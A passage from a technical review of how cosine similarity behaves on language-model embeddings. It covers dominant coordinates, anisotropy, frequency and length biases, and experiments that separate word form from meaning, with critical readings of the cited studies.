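| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 15% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 95% |

The last two columns measure different problems. A large coordinate with the same value for every token raises all cosines but barely affects their order, while one that varies a lot from token to token also affects which pairs count as similar. In the late layers of these transformers, the dominant coordinates both raised the cosines and affected their order. Removing one to five of the 768 coordinates largely changed which tokens counted as similar.

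In all four transformers, these coordinates took unusual values at the first position in the text, at full stops, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. A researcher who compares sentence-initial words with other words could easily mistake this effect of position for a difference in meaning.

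Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the models relied on the dominant coordinates. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on the cosine and its effect on the predictions was milder in BERT, where removing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one. So these coordinates have some effect on the models' behaviour, but they contribute far more to the cosine.

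When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the top five coordinates, several of the original findings disappeared. The average cosine similarity between random tokens stayed below 0.25 in every layer of every model. Occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in all layers, including GPT-2's last. Ethayarajh had also found that in GPT-2, words in the same sentence were no more alike than random words. Without the five coordinates, words in the same sentence grew more alike with depth, as one would expect if local context shapes the vectors.

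### Centring, standardising and ranking

Researchers can centre hidden states, as they can output vectors, by subtracting an average. For hidden states, they take the average over a large sample of text. Centring removes a shared constant, like the 100 in the example above, but it does not help much if the large coordinate also varies. Suppose the first coordinate averages 100 and the others average 0. Centring turns (110, 1, 0) and (110, 0, 1) into (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which still have a cosine of 0.99.

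Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 for the first coordinate and 1 for the others, the same two vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because some coordinates varied much more than others. They also found that, overall, standardising produced the cosines that best matched human ratings.

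Pearson correlation is also a centred cosine, but it subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates, whereas centring the embeddings subtracts each coordinate's mean over many words. With hundreds of coordinates, most of them near 0, one large value barely changes the vector's mean, so that value stays large after the subtraction. Even with three coordinates, the correlation between (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) is 0.9998. Switching from cosine to Pearson correlation therefore does not correct for dominant coordinates.

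Spearman correlation replaces each coordinate by its rank within its own vector before correlating. The two vectors become (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2), and the correlation falls to 0.5. In a vector of 768 numbers, a giant coordinate just gets the highest rank. Spearman correlation needs no average over a corpus, but it discards the size of every difference, so a coordinate slightly above the next-ranked one counts the same as one far above it.

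Two other corrections work on directions that combine many coordinates. All-but-the-top, a method first proposed for static embeddings, centres the vectors and removes the few directions along which they vary most. Whitening rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This undoes the stretches described in the previous section. If two models' hidden states differ only by an invertible matrix, whitening both on the same texts gives them the same cosines.

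All these corrections except ranking depend on the sample of text. Centring vectors on a collection of recipes removes what the recipes have in common, so two kitchen words that would be close if centred on Wikipedia may have a negative cosine. Standardising and whitening also magnify coordinates or directions that hardly vary, which may contain mostly noise. Removing the top directions can delete the property under study. For example, all-but-the-top would remove the yearly circle first if it were applied only to the vectors for the twelve months.

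### When the correction helps

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when this trade is worth making. Parupudi compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, using seven test sets of sentence pairs that people had labelled for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. For each model, Parupudi calculated the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. This share was above 1% in nine models, which Parupudi calls crowded, and below 1% in the other ten.

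The best alternative measure improved on cosine's rank correlation with the labels by an average of only 0.001 in the ten well-spread models, compared with 0.055 in the nine crowded ones. Almost all of the improvement in the crowded models came from using Spearman correlation between the vectors. Pearson correlation and cosine gave practically identical results in every model. The variance share predicted the size of the improvement, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the nineteen models.

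Parupudi then removed the top ten directions from every model. In the crowded models, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures lost most of their advantage. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect, so the improvement did not come just from using fewer dimensions. In the well-spread models, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014 on average, because those directions contained useful information.

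The results also show that average cosine, Ethayarajh's measure, is a poor guide to whether a model needs correcting. In E5-large, a model fine-tuned to produce text embeddings, random sentence pairs have an average cosine of 0.70, but the most variable coordinate accounts for only 0.2% of the variance, and no other measure does noticeably better than cosine. In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, random pairs have a lower average cosine, 0.57, but one coordinate accounts for 15% of the variance, and the best alternative improves on cosine by 0.067.

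Most of the well-spread models had been fine-tuned to give texts with similar meanings a high cosine and other texts a low one, but E5-Mistral-7B was crowded despite such training, and multilingual BERT was well spread without it. Researchers who study what a language model represents usually work with the hidden states of the original model, so they are more likely than people who build search engines to encounter a crowded space.

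### Depth and massive activations in left-to-right models

Nearly all current large language models read from left to right, and they differ from BERT in how anisotropy varies across layers. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues measured anisotropy in *The Shape of Learning* (2023) as the share of variance along the single most variable direction. Centring the embeddings does not remove this kind of anisotropy. In left-to-right models, including Llama 2 and models from the OPT and Falcon families, the share was highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late ones. In BERT and its relatives, it was fairly even across layers. In the left-to-right models whose training they followed, the share grew and then levelled off.

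Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the concentration in the middle layers to massive activations, which are coordinates thousands of times larger than usual. These occur mainly on the first token, which is often a special marker for the start of the text. The researchers found the pattern in models of 410 million to 120 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen2 and GPT OSS. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction.

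If the squared length of the first token's vector is c times the total squared length of all the other tokens' vectors, then a single direction accounts for at least c/(c + 1) of the overall total. With c = 10, that minimum is about 91%, whatever directions the other vectors point in. To test whether the first token's long vector causes the collapse towards one direction, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feedforward network's contribution to that token in Llama 3 8B. The token's vector stayed about as long as the others, and the middle layers no longer collapsed. In the last layers of unmodified models, the other tokens' vectors grow longer and the imbalance in length largely disappears.

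Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues included the first token in their calculation, so a share of 91% does not mean that the other words in the text have similar vectors. First tokens may also account for part of the pattern that Razzhigaev and colleagues found. But crowding is not confined to first tokens. For the left-to-right models without fine-tuning, Parupudi used either the text's last token or an average over all its tokens, and the embeddings from all of these models were crowded.

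Including the first token when averaging a text's token vectors can make comparisons between texts unreliable. Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and points the same way in every text, while 20 other tokens have vectors of length 1. The sum of those 20 vectors has a length of at most 20, so the average points almost exactly along the first token's vector. Any two such texts have a cosine similarity above 0.999, regardless of their content. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

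High anisotropy does not show that a layer has lost information. In a small analysis, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found that the vectors of different inputs tended to be further from identical in the more anisotropic layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the hidden states often did best in the middle layers, where the concentration is strongest.

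### Word frequency

Cosines also depend on how often a word occurred in the training text. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied this in BERT, whose training text is mostly public, which let them estimate how often each word occurred. Their first dataset has 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word, labelled by whether the word has the same sense in both. For example, "avoid" has the same sense in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball".

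They analysed the same-sense and different-sense pairs separately, so that a difference in meaning could not be mistaken for an effect of frequency. In both groups, more frequent words had lower cosines, and frequency alone explained 13% to 14% of the variation. The effect remained after they controlled for how many dictionary senses the word had, whether it was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences.

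The effect was large for common words. The researchers used a cosine threshold of 0.8, which best separated same-sense from different-sense pairs overall. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, human annotators labeled 54% as having the same sense, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold. In a second dataset, where people had rated the similarity of two words in context on a scale of 1 to 10, frequent words again had lower cosines than their ratings would predict, including when the two words were different.

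Zhou and colleagues suggest that frequent words have lower cosines because their vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they computed the smallest sphere containing the vectors of ten occurrences. The sphere's radius had a 0.62 correlation with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Their argument that larger spheres lead to lower cosines covers only two dimensions, and they present the explanation as a conjecture. They also used uncorrected cosines from BERT's last four layers. Timkey and van Schijndel found a single dominant coordinate in those layers, which might cause part of the effect.

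When the researchers added word frequency to their formula for predicting the human ratings from the cosine, the explained variation rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that shortens each vector in the calculation according to the word's frequency and reportedly resolves the underestimation.

Frequency was already a problem with static embeddings, but in a different way. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reported that words of similar frequency had closer vectors than their meanings warranted. An experiment can therefore go wrong if the pairs that share the target property contain rarer words than the control pairs, or if the two words in each pair are closer in frequency than those in the control pairs. Choosing words of comparable frequency for all conditions avoids both problems.

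### Token counts and comparisons between languages

To compare whole texts, researchers often average the vectors of all the tokens in each text and take the cosine of the two averages. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that this cosine depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a random part of its own. Averaging preserves the common part, but the random parts partly cancel, and the more tokens there are, the more they cancel. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

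1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the squared length of the random part divided by that of the common part. If two single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, then ρ is 1. Two unrelated texts of 10 tokens each would have a cosine of 0.91, and two of 100 tokens each would have 0.99. Real tokens are not independent of each other, so the exact numbers will differ, but Mitra and Kumar confirmed the dependence on length with random vectors that had no meaning at all.

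They use this result to question claims that multilingual models work internally through English and that code models work through Python. Their main data are 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they calculated how much closer the other languages' solutions were to the Python version than to each other. Across four code models, the ratio of the shortest version's token count to the longest version's explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this "Python proximity". In Mistral-7B, a general language model, the same ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosines between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

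These results show that token counts affect such comparisons, but Mitra and Kumar's explanation of Python's apparent closeness does not follow from their formula. They argue that Python looks similar to other languages because its programs use fewer tokens, but the formula gives shorter texts lower cosines. With ρ = 1, a 50-token Python program would have a cosine of 0.985 with a 100-token Java program, while 100-token programs in Java and JavaScript would have a cosine of 0.990. Their regression is consistent with the formula, since Python proximity was higher for problems where the versions had more equal lengths. Using the formula to correct for length should therefore make Python look closer to the other languages.

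A first token with a very large vector could have the opposite effect. If the average includes this token, it has more weight in a short text, so it pulls the averages of short texts towards the same direction. The net influence of length therefore has to be measured for each model and averaging method.

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing the averaged cosine with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes matched tokens from two texts and compares the similarities among the tokens in one text with those in the other. In CodeLlama-7B, length and two other predictors explained 13% of the variation in Python proximity when it was measured with CKA, compared with 72% for cosine, and the effect of length changed sign. For English and French in Mistral-7B, the average CKA was 0.9997, which they take as evidence that the two languages' representations really converge.

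That evidence is weaker than the number makes it seem. The researchers matched tokens across languages by identical spelling, which limited them to tokens such as names and numerals, and some sentence pairs had as few as three matches. Matched tokens start from the same vector, so their embeddings would be partly similar even if the model represented nothing about the translation. Mitra and Kumar also suggest comparing texts with equal token counts, which is a more direct control.

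Comparisons between languages also need a separate baseline for each language. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, found that the average cosine between random sentences in multilingual BERT was 0.49 for English and 0.69 for Swahili. A cosine of 0.65 is therefore below average for a pair of Swahili sentences but above average for an English pair.

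### What a corrected cosine still leaves open

Correction makes the cosine depend on more of the vector, but does not identify what the vectors have in common. Even after centring on general text removes what all sentences share, two sentences can have similar embeddings because they share a topic, words or grammar.

Vectors can also contain the same information while pointing in different directions. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared several ways of representing a sentence, including the average of its token vectors and the vector of a special token added to the start of the text. In Electra, a relative of BERT, these two vectors were almost at right angles, yet probes did about equally well with either on a benchmark of 216 tasks covering grammar, meaning and reasoning. A system trained to recognise phrase structure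 from one kind of vector also worked on the other.

In the multilingual version of RoBERTa, the two vectors were very close but led to quite different results on the same benchmark. Dominant coordinates could explain this closeness. Hämmerl and colleagues found that random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in that model's output layer, and that a single coordinate contributed 89% of it. Neither dominant coordinates nor a correction that only rescales the cosine could explain why Electra's two vectors perform equally well despite being at right angles.

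Even in a well-spread space, sentences with the same words can have a high cosine when their meanings differ. PAWS, one of Parupudi's test sets, consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, often in a different order, and only some of the pairs are paraphrases. In the ten well-spread models, the cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.24 with the paraphrase labels, compared with 0.59 for pairs of questions from the website Quora, which also have yes-or-no labels. These models' vectors had no dominant coordinate to correct, and no other measure did better on PAWS.

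## Experiments that separate meaning from word form and context

The PAWS results show that similar wording can keep cosine similarity high when the meaning changes, but they don't show how much wording and meaning each contribute. To estimate this, a researcher has to vary the two separately.

### Crossing word form with meaning

A factorial design varies two factors and includes every combination of them. If the factors are word form and meaning, there are four kinds of pair:

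| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both for savings | "bank" for savings and "bank" of a river |
| Different word | "bank" of a river and "shore" | "bank" for savings and "violin" |

Comparing the cells in the top row shows how much meaning matters when the word stays the same, and comparing those in the left column shows how much word form matters when the meaning stays the same. The design also tests which factor matters more. If meaning does, "shore" should be closer to the river "bank" than the savings "bank" is.

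*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* applies this design to 407 English nouns and verbs, each with two distant senses in WordNet, a database of word senses. The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people labelled the sense of each word. The researchers compared the activations inside each layer's feedforward network (3,072 numbers per token in GPT-2) rather than hidden states. The outputs of the attention operation showed the same pattern.

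In all nine models, the average cosine similarity was highest for the same word in the same sense, followed by the same word in different senses, then synonyms, then unrelated words. So shared meaning raised the similarity, but shared word form raised it more.

### The lexical contribution ratio

The researchers summarise the four averages in a lexical contribution ratio. If S is an average similarity and the subscript names what the two items share, the ratio is

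R = (S_form − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

To see what it measures, suppose that two unrelated words have an average similarity of b, that sharing a form adds w, and that sharing a meaning adds m. Then

S_both = b + w + m
S_form = b + w
S_meaning = b + m
S_neither = b

and therefore

R = (w − m) / (w + m)

The ratio is 1 if only form matters, 0 if form and meaning matter equally, and −1 if only meaning matters.

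For LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average over layers was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms, and the ratio was 0.45. The difference between the two averages, 0.041, is w − m, and dividing it by the ratio gives about 0.091 for w + m. So w is about 0.066 and m about 0.025, which means that sharing a form added roughly 2.6 times as much similarity as sharing a meaning.

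This calculation assumes that the two effects add up. Sharing both a form and a meaning could instead add more or less than w + m, which statisticians call an interaction. The researchers report that the interaction was smaller than 0.04 in every model, and they take this as support for adding the effects. But 0.04 is more than the whole estimated effect of meaning in LLaMA-2-70B, so the limit is too loose to show that the effects can be added in that model. The finding that same-word pairs were more similar than synonyms does not depend on the assumption.

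The ratio fell with depth. In GPT-2 it went from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so form counted about 6.5 times as much as meaning at the start and 1.8 times as much at the end.

### Comparison with the starting vectors

A word's starting vector remains part of its hidden state throughout the model, so the influence of word form might come entirely from the starting vectors. To test this, the researchers calculated the same ratio for the starting vectors alone and checked whether the ratio inside the model was higher. They conclude that it is, and that the model therefore does not merely inherit the effect from the starting vectors.

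| Model | Starting vectors | First layer | Lowest layer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The ratios meet the criterion only in the first layer, and only in left-to-right models. Two smaller models from Pythia, a family of open research models, also meet it in that layer. The researchers list no baseline for LLaMA-2-70B. In GPT-2, the ratio drops to 0.63 in the second layer, below the baseline of 0.71, and stays below the baseline in later layers. BERT and ELECTRA are below their baselines from the first layer on. In the other models, every later layer with a listed value also fails to meet the criterion.

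By the researchers' own standard, most of the effect could come from the starting vector. The pattern fits a simple account in which this vector makes all occurrences of a word similar, and each layer reduces this similarity by adding information about the context.

The comparison does not prove that account either, because the baseline is a different kind of value from the others. When two sentences contain the same form of a word, its starting vectors are identical and have a cosine of 1, whatever the senses. Sharing a meaning therefore cannot make same-word pairs more similar, although it can still make synonyms more similar than unrelated words. Because the effects of form and meaning are not additive in the starting vectors, the ratio cannot be interpreted as it would be if they were.

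### Neurons that do not distinguish the senses

The researchers also examined individual neurons, the coordinates of the feedforward activations. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activation differed between a word's two senses by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if it was fairly active and the difference was below half a standard deviation. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective for a typical word.

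In an ablation, a researcher disables part of a model to see what changes. Here the researchers replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages for 53 words in GPT-2. They measured the effect on perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse.

| Neurons replaced | Change for sentences with sense A | Change for sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
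| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result is clear for sense B. It is weaker for sense A because replacing random neurons changed the perplexity by a similar amount in the other direction. A related test measured how accurately GPT-2 chose words that fit the sense. Replacing sense-selective neurons lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, from 73%, while replacing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point.

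Sense-blind neurons respond similarly to both senses of "bank", which raises the cosine between the word's embeddings in the two senses, but they seem to matter little for predicting the words that go with either sense. Replacing sense-selective neurons changed the predictions 3 to 5 times as much as replacing other neurons in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

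A word's sense can be identified from GPT-2's neurons even though word form dominates the cosines. For 20 ambiguous nouns in Wikipedia sentences, a classifier that used all the neurons identified the sense 88.3% of the time. One restricted to sense-blind neurons, which hardly distinguish the senses individually, still reached 83.6%, suggesting that these neurons can distinguish them together.

### Removing the directions of word form

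If the influence of word form lies along a few directions, removing those directions should leave similarities that reflect meaning better. For 62 words with synonyms, the researchers subtracted the synonym's average activations from the word's. They found the directions along which these differences varied most and removed the top 20, out of 3,072 in GPT-2 and 8,192 in Pythia-1B.

The paper reports that this reduced the gap between same-word pairs and synonyms by 37% to 51%, but those percentages match the fall in the lexical contribution ratio. The gap itself shrank by 61% in GPT-2 (from 0.119 to 0.047) and by 66% in Pythia-1B (from 0.097 to 0.033). The paper also describes same-word similarity as rising and synonym similarity as falling, which would have widened the gap. The figures are consistent only if those signs are reversed, so that uses of the same word in different senses became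 less similar and synonyms became more similar.

With 50 directions removed, synonyms scored higher in both models. But 62 difference vectors span at most 62 directions, so removing 50 deletes most of what separates those 62 words from their synonyms, and the gap was almost certain to close. The result would be stronger evidence if it held for words that weren't used to find the directions.

### What the four-way design leaves uncontrolled

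Synonyms usually differ in more than form. Differences in connotation, grammar, frequency or number of tokens could lower their similarity and make meaning look less important than it is. The researchers found suitable synonyms for only 251 of the 407 words. They also took each word's activations from its last token, so for words split into several tokens, they compared the activations at a fragment.

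The same-word pairs have the opposite problem. WordNet may place two senses far apart even if one is a metaphor based on the other, as with the foot of a person and the foot of a mountain. Some of the similarity that the researchers attribute to word form may therefore come from related meanings.

Local context also varies between the cells. Two sentences about savings banks probably both mention money, while a sentence about a river bank does not. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared sense from that of similar neighbouring words.

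### Triplets with a misleading distractor

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* extends the comparison of form and meaning to whole sentences. Each test item is a triplet of an anchor sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that repeats most of the anchor's words but means something else. One anchor describes a motorcycle parked inside a building. Its paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and its distractor is the anchor with "inside" changed to "outside".

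A model passes a triplet if the anchor a and the paraphrase p are closer to each other than either is to the distractor x. Over N triplets, the success rate is

SR = (1/N) Σ 1[ dist(a, p) < min{ dist(a, x), dist(p, x) } ]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers scaled all vectors to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of that length is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the closest pair is also the pair with the highest cosine. If the vectors were unrelated to wording or meaning, each of the three pairs would be equally likely to be the closest, and the success rate would be about one third. A rate well below that means whatever the distractor shares with the anchor affects the distances more than shared meaning does.

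The researchers tested every layer of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and of two text embedding models. They used 125,000 triplets from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and 4,752 from SugarCrepe++, a collection of image captions.

Averages of token vectors generally did better than the last token's vector. The success rate with averages often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in the upper ones. Models with and without instruction training performed nearly identically up to the middle layers, after which the instruction-trained ones improved faster. On the captions, however, many failures remained even in the top layers.

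The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, but this is weak evidence that they capture the meaning of a statement. An anchor there might be about where Justin Fleming came from. The paraphrase also names Justin Fleming, while the distractor is about where Andrew Durante came from, so a vector that encoded only the name would pass. On the captions, the same models did best when the distractor changed the main object. They did poorly when it changed only a property, such as whether pizza boxes were open or closed, or a relation, such as inside or outside.

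The dip in the middle layers is harder to interpret. The researchers trained linear probes to identify each token from its hidden state, and the probes were least accurate in roughly the layers where the triplet failures peaked. A layer can therefore be sensitive to shared wording even when a linear probe identifies the words less accurately. The researchers suggest that the middle layers suppress the surface form before they have organised the meaning.

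But they averaged the vectors over all tokens, including the first. In many left-to-right models, the first token's vector is very long in the middle layers, which could produce part of the dip. Their account also conflicts with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' finding that classifiers often did best in the middle layers.

Triplets do not control for sentence structure. The motorcycle is the subject of the anchor and the distractor, but the building is the subject of the paraphrase. A failure could therefore come from differences in word order or length rather than the number of shared words. A stricter test would add paraphrases that keep the anchor's structure and distractors that change it.

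Errors of this kind affect practical uses of embeddings. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing contextual embeddings, and for 64% of the documents tested it scored a distractor with similar wording at least as high as the reference summary. In the same study, editing single facts in a model changed its top prediction for 57% of unrelated prompts that shared wording with the edited fact and for 49% of those that did not. Shared wording thus affected the model's output as well as the cosine similarities between its embeddings.

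### Phrases and idioms

Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger had already found a similar problem with two-word phrases in 2020. They correlated the similarity of phrase vectors with human similarity ratings, and trained classifiers to decide from the vectors whether two phrases were paraphrases. In ordinary test sets, phrases that share words are often similar in meaning, so a model could score well just by detecting the shared words.

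They therefore repeated both tests with pairs of phrases in which the amount of word overlap gave no clue to the answer. "Arms control" and "control arms", for instance, consist of the same two words. If every pair in a test is like this, overlap cannot explain why people rate some pairs as more similar than others. In *"Understanding" and prediction*, a talk about this research, Ettinger (2022) reports that the controlled tests gave no indication that the vectors encoded the meaning of phrases as people understand them. The vectors seemed to reflect mostly the individual words.

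The experiments used the models of 2020, and Ettinger acknowledges that the information might have been outside the vectors tested. Reversed pairs are also an imperfect control, since some of them, like "control arms", are unusual phrases that may be rare in a model's training data.

Idioms offer another way to separate the meaning of a phrase from that of its words. He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, assembled 280 English and 180 Portuguese noun compounds, ranging from literal ones like "research project" to idioms like "eager beaver". They replaced each compound in several ways. For example, in a sentence that calls John Paul II "an effective front man for the catholic church", they replaced "front man" with "representative", which preserves the meaning. They also tried "forepart woman", which swaps each word for a near-synonym or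 related word and loses the idiom, and "battlefront serviceman", a random phrase matched to the original for frequency.

The random phrase is a baseline for the similarity that comes from the shared sentence alone. He and colleagues rescaled the similarities so that this baseline is the bottom of the scale. They also measured whether the true synonym was closer to the original than the distractor was. They tested models from static embeddings to LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters, and concluded that the high raw similarities were misleading. The models relied on clues from the component words and did not represent the idioms accurately.

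They matched the random phrases for frequency, but not the synonyms. A true synonym may be a single word, like "representative", while the word-by-word replacement always has two words. The replacements can also sound odd, and a model may respond to the oddness as well as to the meaning.

### Changing one letter

A synonym changes the form and keeps the meaning, but it also has its own pattern of use in the training text. A spelling mistake is a smaller change. In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) took 68,725 words from Wikipedia text and replaced one random letter in each, for example changing "contenders" to "contelders". They gave the models both versions in the same 100-word context and compared the vectors from the last layer. If the vectors mainly encode meaning, one wrong letter should change them little, because a reader can easily tell which word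 was intended.

The researchers tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They measured similarity with Spearman correlation as well as cosine, to limit the influence of dominant coordinates. For words stored as a single token, the correlation between the embeddings of the correct and misspelt versions averaged only about 0.5, even with the full context. Context raised the correlation noticeably in BERT and XLNet but made almost no difference in BLOOM, RoBERTa and the larger versions of GPT-2.

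The cause seems to be the way models split words into tokens. GPT-2 has a single token for "contenders" but splits "contelders" into "cont", "e", "ld" and "ers". The two versions have no token in common, so the model starts from different vectors.

Words that already had many tokens were much less sensitive, with similarities close to 1. Matthews and colleagues take this as evidence that models can in principle use context to correct errors. But such a word may keep most of its tokens when one letter changes, and the shared tokens would make the averages similar without any correction.

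The researchers also say that 40% to 60% of a word's semantic identity is lost, but a correlation of 0.5 does not mean that half the meaning has gone. Interpreting that value requires knowing the correlation for two unrelated words in the same position. If that were 0.1, a misspelt word would still be much closer to its original than to other words.

Some of the difference between the embeddings of a word and its misspelling may also be appropriate. A misspelling provides information that can help a model predict the rest of the text, such as that more errors are likely. Replacing letters at random also sometimes produces another real word, such as "ward" from "word", which changes the meaning. A misspelling usually increases the number of tokens, so the comparison is often between a single vector and an average of several.

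### Two words in the same slot

The spelling experiment and the idiom experiment both hold the surrounding sentence fixed, as Ferret did with "disaster" and "catastrophe". For each noun, Ferret collected synonyms, broader terms ("misfortune" for "disaster"), narrower terms ("tsunami"), words that share its broader term ("adversity"), and the noun's nearest neighbours in a set of static embeddings. To show which relations this method ranks highest, the table gives the percentage of sentences in which each type ranked first.

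| Type of word | Random ranking | ELMo, layer 0 | BERT, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 5.3 | 30.9 | 36.7 |
| Broader term | 6.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Narrower term | 14.5 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Same broader term | 29.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Static neighbour | 44.0 | 46.6 | 32.3 |

Both models strongly favored synonyms over other words in the same category. ELMo's layer 0, which does not use the surrounding sentence, ranked synonyms first slightly more often than its two contextual layers, which did so in 29.3% and 26.9% of sentences. BERT's first layer already reached 33.5%. Most of this tendency therefore seems to come from what the models learned about each word in training, and processing the sentence adds little or nothing.

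This is what the method should isolate, but it limits what a researcher can conclude about a particular occurrence of a word. To show that a contextual embedding reflects a word's sense in its sentence, the researcher would have to compare the ranking with one from static vectors and show that the contextual ranking changes when the sentence calls for a different sense.

Putting two words in the same sentence also doesn't make the comparison between them equal, because the sentence was written for the original word and the replacement may fit less well. Ferret notes this asymmetry. A synonym may rank first because it suits the sentence, while a word in the same category can make the sentence strange, as "misadventure" does when it refers to a disaster that caused tsunamis. Spelling can also affect the ranking. Ferret mentions that the top-ranked word for "ability" is "capability", which contains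 it.

### Estimating what the preceding words contribute

Some experiments have to vary the sentence because the property they study depends on it. For example, "walk" is a noun after "a" and a verb after "to". If its vectors differ between the two uses, the difference might reflect only the preceding words rather than its part of speech.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, address this problem in six left-to-right models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Three are Pythia models, and the other three learned from a much smaller collection of text like that available to children. The researchers studied 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. For each word i in each class c, they averaged the hidden states over many sentences and split the average into four parts:

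M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall mean, α(i) is what a word has in common across its uses, and β(c) is what a class has in common across words. The interaction γ(i, c) is whatever remains. Suppose one coordinate averages 5 for "walk" as a noun, 9 for "walk" as a verb, and 1 for "run" in both uses. The overall mean is 4. "Walk" averages 3 above the mean and verbs average 1 above it, so adding the parts predicts 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 1.

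In the last layer, the part common to all uses of a word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation among occurrences. The part common to a class accounted for 1% to 3%, and the interaction between word and class for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% was specific to the sentence. These proportions agree with the finding that word identity strongly influences similarity. But the part common to all uses of "walk" includes any meaning shared by the noun and the verb, so it does not measure form alone.

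To estimate the influence of the preceding text, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the hidden state at one position from the state at the position before it. They trained it only on words outside the study, so it could not learn anything specific to "walk". They used the map to predict the interaction from the states just before each word, and compared the prediction with the actual interaction. In the last layer, the preceding state accounted for 8% to 21% of the interaction. The share was larger in some earlier layers, up to 44% in one of the models trained on the small collection. Replacing the linear map with a small nonlinear network changed the share by at most 3 percentage points, although the network predicted the hidden states better.

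Houghton and colleagues attribute the other 79% to 92% to the word itself. This is stronger evidence than a plain difference between vectors, but it does not exclude every effect of context. Attention can add information from any earlier token to a word's vector, and the tokens it uses may differ from word to word. The map cannot capture this, because it treats all words alike. The last layer's vectors are also used to predict the next token. "Away" may be a likely next word after "walk" as a verb, and "in" after "walk" as a noun, so the interaction could consist largely of word-specific predictions about what comes next. Some words, such as "book", also change meaning when they change class, and the experiment does not separate this from the change in grammar.

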